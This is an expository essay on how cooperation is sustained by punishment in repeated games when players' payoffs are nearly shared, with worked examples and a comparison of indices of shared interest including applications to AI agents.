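# Cooperation sustained by punishment in games with nearly shared payoffs

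## Repeated games, shared payoffs and punishment

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds and remember the earlier ones, so they can retaliate against a player who cheats. The prospect of losing a partner's cooperation in later rounds can be enough to keep a player honest without a court or contract.

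Most of the theory assumes that players care only about themselves. But relatives, partners in a firm, ants in a colony and copies of an AI system want largely the same thing and disagree only about the rest. They gain little by cheating each other, but their threats may also be weaker, because punishing a partner damages an outcome the punisher also values. The question is whether the gain from cheating or the force of the threat shrinks faster as their payoffs converge.

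### The donation game, once and repeated

A very small model is enough to set the problem up. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, describe two players who decide at the same moment whether to help each other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. Take a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

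| | Other helps | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Refuse** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by refusing. Two selfish players who meet once will therefore both refuse and get 0, although they could have had 2 each by helping. Mutual refusal is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own action. Mutual help is efficient (no other outcome makes one player better off without hurting the other), but it is not an equilibrium. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. A player's temptation, g, is its immediate gain from refusing a helpful partner, which is 1 here.

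Now suppose the two players meet in every period, so that the donation game becomes the stage game of a repeated game. Future payoffs are usually weighted by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next period counts as δ today, a payoff of 1 in the period after that counts as δ², and so on. Getting 2 in every period, starting today, is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which sums to 2/(1−δ). The algebra is the same whether δ represents patience or the probability that there will be a next period.

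Suppose both players follow a simple rule. Help as long as nobody has ever refused; after any refusal, never help again. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, present this rule under its usual name, grim trigger. It is a case of Nash reversion, that is, punishment by going back to an equilibrium of the stage game, and the standard reference for the idea is Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. A player who keeps to the rule gets 2/(1−δ). A player who refuses today gets 3 now and 0 from then on. Keeping to the rule is at least as good if

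2/(1−δ) ≥ 3, that is, δ ≥ 1/3.

The same condition is more useful when written as a temptation set against a future loss. Refusing gains 1 today and costs 2 in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth 2δ/(1−δ) today. Cooperation holds if 1 ≤ 2δ/(1−δ), which again gives 1/3. For any temptation g and any loss L per period, the requirement is

g ≤ δL/(1−δ), or δ ≥ g/(g + L).

The minimum discount factor δ that sustains cooperation therefore depends only on the ratio of temptation to loss. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, defecting against a cooperator gives 3, and mutual defection gives each player 1. The temptation is 1, as in the donation game, but reverting to mutual defection lowers each player's payoff by only 1 per period, so δ must be at least 1/2.

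A threshold of one third is low. If δ is the chance of another meeting, players at the threshold expect one and a half meetings on average. A harsher punishment could not lower the threshold in this game, because a player who never helps gets at least 0 whatever its partner does. This floor is the player's minmax payoff, and here it equals the payoff from mutual refusal. Many other games have harsher punishments than reversion, and with them two very patient players can enforce any feasible outcome that gives both more than their minmax payoffs (the folk theorem).

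### Threats that players would carry out

A threat deters only if the player making it would carry it out. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies are best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies. Grim trigger is subgame perfect when δ is at least 1/3. After a refusal, each player expects the other never to help again, so helping would only lower their own payoff by 1 per period.

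Tit for tat, the rule of helping first and then copying the partner's last move, does not pass this test, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note for the prisoner's dilemma. To see why in the donation game, suppose my partner refuses once and we both go on copying. I refuse while it helps, then it refuses while I help, so my payoffs alternate between 3 and −1 for ever. If I forgive the refusal and help instead, we each get 2 in every period. Forgiving is better for me whenever δ is above 1/3, so players who are more patient than cooperation requires would rather not punish.

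Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the general requirement that punishing must be in the punishers' own interest, so they must be punished themselves if they fail to do it. They also show why discounting makes this hard: each level of punishment has to enforce the one before it, which may require ever harsher penalties, but discounting limits how harsh a penalty can be. Nash reversion avoids this chain of punishments because each player is already doing what is best for them, given what the others are doing.

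The 1/3 figure holds only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they both know, neither helps in that round. Neither then has any future help to lose by refusing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin give this as the classic case where a finite horizon destroys cooperation, though they acknowledge that people seem to cooperate in long finite games. They also cite results in which cooperation can survive a known end if the stage game has more than one equilibrium, because players can then reward good behaviour with the better equilibrium and punish bad behaviour with the worse one.

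A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who never help each other are also in equilibrium at every δ.

### The sharing weight

To bring in shared payoffs, let each player put a weight α on the other's material payoff and 1−α on its own. The material payoffs are those in the table above. At α = 0 the players are selfish. At α = 0.2, a player who refuses a helpful partner values the result at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2, and the helpful partner values it at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2. The game becomes:

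| α = 0.2 | Other helps | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2, 2 | −0.2, 2.2 |
| **Refuse** | 2.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one, because a weight of one fifth on the other player's payoff reduces the temptation to defect from 1 to 0.2. In general, with weight α, the temptation is (1−α) × 1 − α × 3 = 1 − 4α, so it reaches zero at α = 1/4. At α = 1/2 the two players attach the same value to every outcome (2 if both help, 1 if one does, 0 if neither does), so the donation game becomes a common-interest game. The weight can represent affection, but the same table also applies to partners who pool part of their income and to two programs whose designer has written part of each one's score into the other's objective.

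Other papers use different scales, and the numbers are easy to confuse. Povey (2011), in *The socially optimal level of altruism*, gives a player's own payoff a weight of 1 and the payoffs of others a weight of θ. Dividing the weights used above by 1−α leaves the players' choices unchanged and gives θ = α/(1−α). An α of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a θ of 0.25, and payoffs are fully shared when α = 1/2, or θ = 1. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of the whole group's welfare to each player's own payoff. On that scale, payoffs coincide only in the limit, as the multiple grows without bound. They compare several such formulas from the literature on altruism and find that simple transformations convert one into another. Readers still need to know which scale is in use to interpret a value such as 0.5.

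### Why closeness cuts both ways

Povey separates three effects of caring more about others. Harming them becomes less attractive, which reduces both temptation and the willingness to punish. At least some punishments also become less severe. For example, a fine whose proceeds go to other people hurts less if the payer cares about them. Bernheim and Stark (1988) had already argued, in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal.

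To illustrate with the donation game, suppose one player has cheated and then goes back to helping, while the other withholds help for one period as a punishment. The punishment reduces the cheat's utility by 3(1−α) − α = 3 − 4α, which is 3 for a selfish player, 2.2 at α = 0.2 and only 1 when payoffs are fully shared. The punisher gains 1 − 4α by withholding help. This equals the gain from cheating, because refusing to help yields the same gain whatever the partner does. Both incentives therefore reach zero at α = 1/4. Above that point, mutual refusal is no longer an equilibrium, so players cannot credibly threaten to revert to it, but they do not need the threat because they no longer want to cheat.

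Severity also depends on the form of the punishment. If both players stop helping, each player's payoff falls from 2 to 0. Because both lose the same amount, the loss is 2 at every α. The temptation to defect shrinks as α rises while this loss stays constant, so the threshold for δ in the donation game falls.

Conitzer and Oesterheld construct a game in which each player can still gain by deviating from cooperation, although the players are almost perfectly aligned. Two AI agents each supply part of a service, whose overall quality is that of the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus if it supplied the lower quality. If they tie, they split the bonus. With qualities from 0 to 7 and a bonus of 4, two agents that both choose 7 get 9 each, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same reasoning applies at every quality above 0, so when the game is played once,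 the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. Learning algorithms that follow only their own agent's payoff would typically end up there as well. Adding more quality levels while keeping the same bonus brings the agents as close to perfect alignment as one likes, relative to what is at stake, but the only equilibrium is still for both to choose 0.

Repetition lets players sustain the highest quality in this game. Deviating from it gains a player 1, and reverting to the lowest quality reduces the payoff by 7 per period, so a discount factor δ of 1/8 is enough. If the highest quality is N, the required δ is 1/(N + 1), which goes to zero as N grows and the players' interests become more closely aligned. Near-identical interests therefore make punishment more effective relative to the temptation in this game. In Povey's model, by contrast, altruism that is close to full but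 short of it rules out the efficient outcome. Both results are valid, and they differ because the payoffs' convergence affects the available punishments differently in the two games.

### Conflict and miscoordination

Players with nearly the same aims can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with cheating. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, start from a game in which two players each choose between two actions. If they match on one action both get 2, if they match on the other both get 1, and if they fail to match both get 0. Their payoffs are identical everywhere. Yet matching on the inferior action is an equilibrium, since a player who leaves it alone gets 0, and it remains one when the game is repeated. (They call such games "games with common payoffs" and keep "common interests" for a weaker condition, that one pair of payoffs is better for both players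 than every other pair.)

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this kind of failure miscoordination and reserve "conflict" for failures between agents whose objectives differ. To illustrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model had anything to gain from blocking the vehicle, but they lacked a common convention. Agents with the same preferences who can talk can easily solve this problem if one announces what it will do and the others follow, since none of them has a reason to lie.

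Hammond and colleagues classify players' failures to cooperate as miscoordination even when their objectives are only approximately equal, which puts nearly shared payoffs on the border between miscoordination and conflict. I would call the problem a conflict that punishment can address if any player would gain, however little, by unilaterally leaving the efficient outcome. Otherwise, it is a coordination problem, and punishment has nothing to deter.

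The two problems are connected because a bad equilibrium, even one that everyone dislikes, is still an equilibrium, so players would carry out a threat to return to it. In Aumann and Sorin's game there is nobody to deter. But if the game included a small temptation to cheat, players could punish a cheat by matching on the inferior action, which would hurt the punisher as much as the cheat.

The question has some practical importance for AI agents. Software is easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues expect that a single operator will often deploy many agents on one task, with goals far closer than those of any two people. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that different people may use near-copies of the same agent, so that almost identical software serves different interests. Conitzer asks whether a network of self-driving cars is one agent or many. If the cars have a single objective, the only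 possible problem between them is miscoordination. When each car acts for its own occupant, the occupants still share an interest in avoiding a collision, but their interests may conflict over who goes first.

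## Measures of how far payoffs are shared

The sharing weight α describes players who care about each other's payoffs to a known degree, but often that degree is unknown. The payoffs of two self-driving cars, for example, come from their routes and passengers, so we have to work out from those payoffs how much the cars have in common. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to do this, mostly for purposes other than deciding whether the players need a threat of punishment.

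### The common part and the conflict part

Many of the measures rest on the same piece of arithmetic. If two players get u1 and u2 in some outcome, then

u1 = (u1 + u2)/2 + (u1 − u2)/2
u2 = (u1 + u2)/2 − (u1 − u2)/2.

The first term is the same for both players, and the second is what one has at the other's expense. Applied to every outcome, this splits any two-player game into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game, in which the two payoffs always add up to zero. Here is the split for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1:

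| Outcome | Payoffs | Common part | Conflict part (row player) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Players would cooperate if they cared only about the common part and defect if they cared only about the conflict part, where defecting gains 2.5 whatever the other player does. The temptation to defect on a cooperator is 2, which is the gain of 2.5 in the conflict part minus a loss of 0.5 in the common part. In any two-player game, a player is tempted to deviate from an outcome when it would gain more in the conflict part than it would lose in the common part.

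### The share of conflict in the payoffs

Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, turn the split into a number between 0 and 1, which they call the CCI. The first step is to subtract from each player's payoffs that player's own average over all outcomes. If v1 and v2 are what remains, then for two players

CCI = Σ(v1 − v2)² / 2Σ(v1² + v2²),

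where the sums run over all outcomes. This is the share of the variation in payoffs that belongs to the conflict part. A common-interest game scores 0 and a zero-sum game scores 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the average payoff is 2.25, so the row player's remainders are 0.75, −2.25, 2.75 and −1.25. The index is 50/59, or about 0.85. The donation game scores 0.80.

With N players, the common part is the average of everyone's remainders, and the index is the sum of squared distances from that average, divided by the sum of squared remainders. Demuynck and colleagues work this out for a public goods game, in which each player splits an endowment between itself and a pot. Let k be what every player gets back for each unit that anyone pays in. Then

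CCI = (N − 1) / ((kN − 1)² + N − 1).

When kN = 1, paying in only moves money around, and the index is 1. It falls as the pot becomes more productive.

The index also moves in the expected direction in contests. In an experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, two players divided their resources between fighting and producing a prize that they fought over. The index was 0.236 when the prize was split in proportion to fighting effort, and 0.433 when a small lead in effort had a much larger effect on the split. Contestants spent more on fighting and earned less in the second case. The index is about 0.48 for a Tullock contest, in which both bidders for a prize pay their bids whether or not they win, when a higher bid gives a similarly large advantage. Demuynck and colleagues report that, across the classes of games they examined, people behaved more cooperatively where the index was lower.

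That is decent evidence that the index captures something people respond to, but what it captures doesn't seem to be temptation. Using data that Mengel had assembled on prisoner's dilemmas, they found that the index had a correlation of −0.01 with temptation (standard error 0.10) and 0.64 with "risk", which Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe as the incentive to defect against a defector. Someone trying to keep two players cooperating needs to know the temptation, and the index was uninformative about it in these data.

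### What the players could agree on with side payments

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai use the same split to determine what each player should get if the players can sign a contract and pay each other. Their cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, gives the row player the highest payoff in the common part plus the value of the conflict part, and gives the column player the same payoff minus that value. The conflict part is a zero-sum game, and its value is the payoff that the row player can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the highest payoff in the common part is 3 and the value of the conflict part is 0, so each player gets 3.

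The conflict part serves as a threat here. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, a working-paper version, describes earlier arbitration schemes in which the players first chose threats in the original game. The schemes then divided the gains from agreement, starting from the outcome of those threats. Kalai and Kalai show that the major schemes of this kind all give the same result when two players can transfer money. This result assumes that the contract will hold, so it does not measure how hard the agreement would be to enforce without one.

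Three games that Demuynck and colleagues compare make this plain. The first is Kalai and Kalai's own example of two hot-dog vendors, each of whom chooses A or B:

| Outcome (row, column) | Game I (vendors) | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 20, 40 | 10, 60 | 350, −150 |
| A, B | 40, 200 | 95, 145 | −180, 420 |
| B, A | 100, 80 | 40, 90 | −220, 380 |
| B, B | 50, 100 | 15, 65 | 350, −150 |
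| **Coco value** | 95, 145 | 95, 145 | 95, 145 |
| **CCI** | 0.514 | 0 | 0.997 |

In all three games, the highest total payoff is 240, at (A, B), and the coco value is the same. The games differ if the players cannot pay each other and want to keep playing (A, B). In Game II, neither player would deviate. The row player gains 10 by switching to B in Game I, and 530 in Game III. The CCI ranks the three games correctly here, but the next examples show that it doesn't always do so.

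### Splits that follow incentives

Another family of decompositions is based on the fact that a player's incentives depend only on how its own choice changes its payoff. In *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) call two games strategically equivalent if every such change is the same in both. The part of a player's payoff that depends only on the other players' choices is "non-strategic", and adding or removing it changes nobody's best response.

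A potential game is strategically equivalent to a common-interest game. Harmonic games are at the other extreme. In matching pennies, for example, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so one of them always wants to switch. Candogan and co-authors showed that every finite game is the sum of a potential part, a harmonic part and a non-strategic part. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) presents this result alongside that of Hwang and Rey-Bellet, who divide a game into four parts: a common-interest part, a zero-sum part, a part strategically equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game, and the non-strategic part. The first two are adjusted so that each player's payoffs sum to zero across that player's own actions.

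These decompositions were built to study equilibrium and learning. In fictitious play, for example, each player chooses the best response to the average of the other's past choices. This process converges in potential games and in two-player zero-sum games, and Chen and colleagues found conditions under which it also converges in mixtures of the two. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) uses the simpler common and conflict parts to study when learning becomes chaotic.

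The potential and harmonic parts of a game give a strange result for the prisoner's dilemma when used as measures of shared interest. In the donation game, helping lowers my payoff by 1 whatever my partner does, and whether I receive 3 depends only on my partner. The 3 is therefore non-strategic. Without it, each player loses 1 by helping and nobody benefits, which is strategically equivalent to a common-interest game in which both players lose 1 for each player who helps. So the donation game is a potential game with no harmonic part, even though Chen and colleagues describe potential games as full cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 has no harmonic part either.

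This is fine for a game that people play once, since the incentives all point towards the same outcome, mutual refusal. For a repeated game, it leaves out too much. A player who withholds help as a punishment takes 3 away from its partner, but the decomposition classes that 3 as non-strategic, so the threat is in the part that gets dropped.

### Correlation and alignment

A simpler approach is to measure whether the players' payoffs rise and fall together. In *Game harmony*, Zizzo and Tan (2011) set out to predict cooperation from a game's raw payoffs, without working out its equilibria, and tested their measures on well-known and randomly generated games. The basic measure for two players is the correlation r between their payoffs across all outcomes, which is 1 in a common-interest game, −1 in a zero-sum game, and −0.69 in the prisoner's dilemma above.

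A more recent measure comes from work on AI agents that act on people's behalf. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, want to separate how similar the agents' preferences are from how competent the agents are. They first put each agent's payoffs into a standard form, by subtracting a constant (in their experiments, the agent's average) and dividing by m, the size of the variation that remains. Call the result n_i for agent i. The group's objective W is then the average of the n_i, with each agent weighted by its m_i, and

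collective alignment = 1 − Σ (m_i / Σ m_j) × (distance between W and n_i).

An agent with a lot at stake therefore gets more weight, both in the group's objective and in the penalty for disagreeing with it. The measure is 1 if and only if all the agents have the same preferences.

Despite their different origins, these measures are closely related. If two players' payoffs vary by the same amount, as they do in any symmetric game, a little algebra gives

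CCI = (1 − r)/2 and collective alignment = 1 − √CCI,

with ordinary Euclidean distance in the second formula. All three then rank games in the same way. For the prisoner's dilemma, the collective alignment is only 0.08.

Collective alignment indicates how much the players must compromise. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If both take the motorway they get 3 each, and if both take the beach road they get 0. Ideally, each car would have the motorway to itself, for an average of 6, but the best achievable average is 4, with one car on each road. They prove that the gap between the ideal and the achievable must shrink to zero as collective alignment approaches 1.

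They also prove that alignment doesn't guarantee a good result. They construct a series of two-player games with fully rational agents in which collective alignment approaches 1, but the loss at the only equilibrium approaches the maximum possible. They account for this with a separate measure, collective capability, which covers whatever lets agents do better than their selfish incentives allow, such as commitments, communication, norms and institutions. Punishment in a repeated game would also fall under this measure.

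Alignment is fairly easy to estimate, which matters for learning agents because their payoffs may never have been written down in full. In simulations with randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment much more accurately than capability from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Capability is harder to estimate because an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved but didn't.

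Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, prove that "optimistic" learning algorithms, which try to anticipate the next change in payoffs, reach equilibrium in harmonic games, where standard algorithms can cycle. They use the potential and harmonic decomposition to classify games and don't propose a score for how aligned the learners are. The *Coopetitive Index* (2025) is a score, but it measures how well a coalition holds together internally in games where the players can freely divide what they earn together. Neither replaces collective alignment when the agents act separately and learn from their own rewards.

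### Measures built on particular deviations

The measures so far depend on every outcome. Another approach is to start from the efficient outcome and work out what it would take to keep the players there.

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is the smallest s for which adding s times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff makes some outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. In the donation game, refusing a helpful partner gains a player 1 and lowers the total from 4 to 2, so s must be at least 1/2. This corresponds to a sharing weight of 1/4, where the temptation to refuse disappears. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting gains a player 2 and lowers the total by only 1, so the selfishness level is 2. In general, the selfishness level is the largest ratio of a player's gain from deviating to the group's resulting loss.

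Willis and co-authors approach the same problem through reward transfers. They find the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, giving the rest to others, if the efficient action is to be its best choice whatever the others do. In the donation game this share is three quarters. The result matters in practice to designers who can mix agents' rewards during training.

An old index by Rapoport and Chammah, described by Grinberg and Hristova, applies only to the prisoner's dilemma. It divides the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the difference between a lone defector's payoff and a lone cooperator's. The index is 2/5 for the prisoner's dilemma above and 1/2 for the donation game, and people cooperate more when it is higher.

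### Rescaling, group size and outcomes that never happen

Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten does not change that player's preferences or incentives. The minimum discount factor δ needed to sustain cooperation also stays the same, because the temptation to defect and the future loss from punishment both grow tenfold. A measure of how far the players' preferences agree should arguably not change either.

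Most of the measures change when one player's payoffs are recorded in different units. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten in a common-interest game raises the CCI from 0 to 0.40, although the two players still want exactly the same thing (they have equivalent utilities, a case that matters for theorems about patient players). The same change to the prisoner's dilemma above lowers the CCI from 0.85 to 0.57. Collective alignment rises from 0.08 to 0.70, because the group's objective is now mostly the objective of the player with the larger numbers. Players with identical preferences, however, have a collective alignment of 1 in any units. Rescaling affects the selfishness level by changing which outcome has the highest total payoff. If one player's payoffs in the donation game are multiplied by ten, the total is highest when that player refuses and the other helps.

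The split into potential and harmonic parts also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma above is no longer a potential game in the strict sense once the two players use different units. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with a broader definition of strategic equivalence that allows each player a separate scale. Changing the units does not affect the correlation r, and it does not affect the CCI if each player's payoffs are first divided by the size of their variation.

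Whether rescaling is an improvement depends on what the payoffs represent. If they are sums of money, rescaling discards real information about the game, such as that one player stands to win a thousand pounds and the other a penny. The coco value needs this information because it involves payments between the players, which make sense only in comparable units. If the payoffs only represent preferences, as they usually do in game theory, the relative size of the two players' numbers is arbitrary, and a measure that depends on it is partly arbitrary too.

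| Measure | Survives rescaling one player's payoffs? | More than two players? | Which outcomes count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCI | No | Yes | All |
| Coco value | No | Not simply | The best total, and the threats |
| Potential and harmonic parts | Only with the broader definition | Yes | All |
| Payoff correlation | Yes | By averaging over pairs | All |
| Collective alignment | Only for identical preferences | Yes | All |
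| Selfishness level | No | Yes | The best total, and deviations from it |

The coco value is hard to extend beyond two players. It depends on what a player can guarantee itself in a zero-sum game, and *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), an early draft of Kalai and Kalai's article, points out that this has no simple counterpart for three or more players, although the common and conflict parts extend easily. The CCI is easy to calculate for any number of players, but its values are hard to compare between groups of different sizes. In the public goods game, the temptation to keep a unit is 1 − k, which disappears at k = 1. The index is then 1/N, so it is 0.5 with two players and 0.1 with ten. Ten players who each get back 0.9 of every unit paid in have an index of only 0.12, although each would still gain by paying nothing.

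The last column of the table matters most for punishment. Suppose each player in the donation game gets a third action that makes both players lose 100, whatever the other does. Neither player would choose it for its own sake. But this shared loss now accounts for nearly all the variation in payoffs, and the CCI falls from 0.80 to less than 0.001. By this measure the players have almost identical interests, yet a player still gains exactly 1 by refusing to help a partner who helps.

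Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only the outcomes that rational players would reach, but decided against it, reasoning that the way people play a game doesn't alter how far their preferences agree. That seems right for a measure of preferences. Another reason to count outcomes that never happen is that players can use them as threats. If both players choose the disastrous action, neither can escape by changing only its own action, so this is an equilibrium they can threaten to revert to. The loss from reversion is then 102 per period, and the minimum δ falls from 1/3 to 1/103. However, an average gives weight to every bad outcome, whether or not the players could use it as a punishment.

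The general version of Demuynck and colleagues' index also allows outcomes to carry different weights, but someone has to choose them. The results also depend on the rule for measuring size. *A Note On Orthogonal Decomposition of Finite Games* (Li, Cheng and He, 2019) compares the usual rule with one that weights each player by its number of actions. The split into potential and harmonic parts is the same under both. Under the second rule, however, the common and conflict parts are independent of each other only if all players have the same number of actions. Without that independence, the CCI is no longer an exact share of the total.

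### Equally close, but only one needs punishment

Two engineers look after the same server. If both check it, each gets 10. If neither does, it fails and each gets 0. If only one checks it, it runs a little less well, and their payoffs add up to 19 instead of 20. In one version of the game, checking is a chore, so the engineer who skips it gets more. In the other, the engineer who checks gets the credit.

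| | Both check | One checks, one skips (checker's payoff first) | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chore** | 10, 10 | 8.5, 10.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Credit** | 10, 10 | 10.5, 8.5 | 0, 0 |

The common part is identical in the two versions, and the conflict part is the same size with its sign reversed. Both versions contain the same pairs of payoffs, so any measure that depends only on the list of pairs must give them the same score. Both are very close to common interest, with a CCI of 0.03, a correlation of 0.94 and a collective alignment of 0.83.

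In the credit version, an engineer who skips loses 1.5, so both will check without any threat. In the chore version, skipping gains 0.5, and if they play only once they can't both be relied on to check. Repetition solves this problem if a cheat has to do all the checking from then on. The cheat will accept this because a payoff of 8.5 is better than letting the server fail. The punishment lowers the cheat's payoff by 1.5 per period, so δ must be at least 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 1/4. The punisher gets 10.5 instead of 10, and so has no reason not to punish. The selfishness level does distinguish the two games, since it is 1/2 for the chore version and 0 for the credit version.

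A prisoner's dilemma would not have worked as the example. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma with two actions, the highest and the lowest payoffs both occur when one player defects on the other, so the widest gap in the game is always a conflict. Its CCI can't fall below 1/2. Nearly shared payoffs with a remaining temptation require either a different structure, like the server's, or more actions, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's game of two agents who each supply part of a service. Calculating the measures for that game and the others gives the following:

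| Game | CCI | Selfishness level | Temptation | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) | 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Donation game | 0.80 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two-part service, qualities 0 to 7 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Two-part service, qualities 0 to 100 | 0.007 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/101 |
| Server, chore version | 0.03 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| Server, credit version | 0.03 | 0 | none | none needed |

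Neither index can replace the minimum δ. The selfishness level measures the incentive to cheat but not how severely players could punish cheating, so it is 1/2 in four of these games even though their minimum δ ranges from 1/3 down to 1/101. The CCI does fall with the minimum δ in the service game, because each additional quality level increases both the variation that the agents share and the punishment. Across games, however, a lower CCI doesn't always mean a lower minimum δ. A sharing weight of 1/4 removes the temptation to cheat from the donation game but leaves its CCI at 0.5. The service game with 101 quality levels still needs a threat of punishment, although its CCI is seventy times smaller.

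## Theorems about very patient players

When players are patient enough, the size of the temptation to cheat stops mattering. In the donation game, a cheat gains 1 once, and a punishment that lowers the cheat's payoff by only 0.01 in every later period cancels that gain if δ is just above 0.99. Theorems about very patient players therefore concern how low a payoff the players can threaten to impose on a cheat and still be willing to carry out the threat.

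### Punishing the cheat and rewarding the punishers

Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem applies to every combination of average payoffs that the players can reach, by switching between outcomes if necessary, and that gives each player more than its minmax payoff. With two players, each such combination has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces it whenever the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. With three or more players, the proof also requires a condition on the payoffs.

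The obvious threat is to hold a cheat to its minmax payoff until it has lost whatever it gained. The trouble is that punishing can hurt more than being punished, as in one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples (row player's payoff first):

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player can hold the other to 0 by playing D. But if the other plays C, this lowers the punisher's payoff from 1 to −2 and the victim's only from 1 to 0. Suppose the players aim for an average payoff slightly above 0 by switching between mutual C and mutual D, since equilibria with low payoffs are useful as threats. A player who plays C when it should play D gains 1. Its partner can cancel the gain by playing D for a while, but gets −2 per period for doing so and will do it only if refusing brings a longer punishment. Discounting limits this chain of ever harsher punishments,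 and in this game the chain cannot be sustained at any δ below 1.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both play D for a fixed number of periods after any deviation, then return to the original plan. The punishment is the same whichever player deviated. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. Deviating then gets a player at most 0 in that period and postpones the return to better payoffs, so both complete the punishment.

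This doesn't carry over to three or more players, because the actions that minmax one player may be incompatible with those that minmax another. Instead, if player j cheats, the others minmax j for long enough to cancel j's gain. They then move permanently to payoffs that include a small bonus for everyone except j. A player who refuses to punish is punished next and loses the bonus for good. However small the bonus, a patient enough player will accept some periods of low payoffs to keep it.

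The players must therefore be able to give the bonus to the punishers without giving it to the cheat. Fudenberg and Maskin ensure this by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so the players can raise any one payoff without changing the others.

### Three players who always get the same

Fudenberg and Maskin show that some such condition is necessary with a game in which three players each choose one of two actions. Each player gets 1 if all three actions match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to the minmax payoff of 0 by choosing different actions, since the third can't match both. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff of less than 1/4, however patient they are.

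The proof uses the fact that each player, even when randomising, must play one of the two actions with probability at least 1/2. Since there are three players, at least two of them must do this for the same action. If the third player chooses that action, all three match with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So in every period, some player can get at least 1/4 immediately.

Now let w be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium, and consider the equilibrium that gives it. If the player who can get 1/4 today does so, what follows is again an equilibrium and is worth at least w on average. This deviation must not pay, so

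w ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δw, which gives w ≥ 1/4.

The players can reach this floor, because if they all toss a fair coin in every period they match a quarter of the time, and none of them can do better alone. If they could not randomise, two of them would choose the same action in every period and the third could join them for a payoff of 1. The same argument would then give w ≥ 1, so only the best outcome could be sustained in equilibrium.

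The threat fails because the punishers share the victim's loss, and nobody can compensate them without compensating the victim too. When δ is exactly 1, players don't discount at all, and Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein had proved that the folk theorem then holds without any condition on the payoffs. Equilibrium payoffs in the matching game can therefore be as low as 0. Fudenberg and Maskin describe this as a discontinuity, because the payoffs can't fall below 1/4 at any δ less than 1.

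### Equivalent utilities

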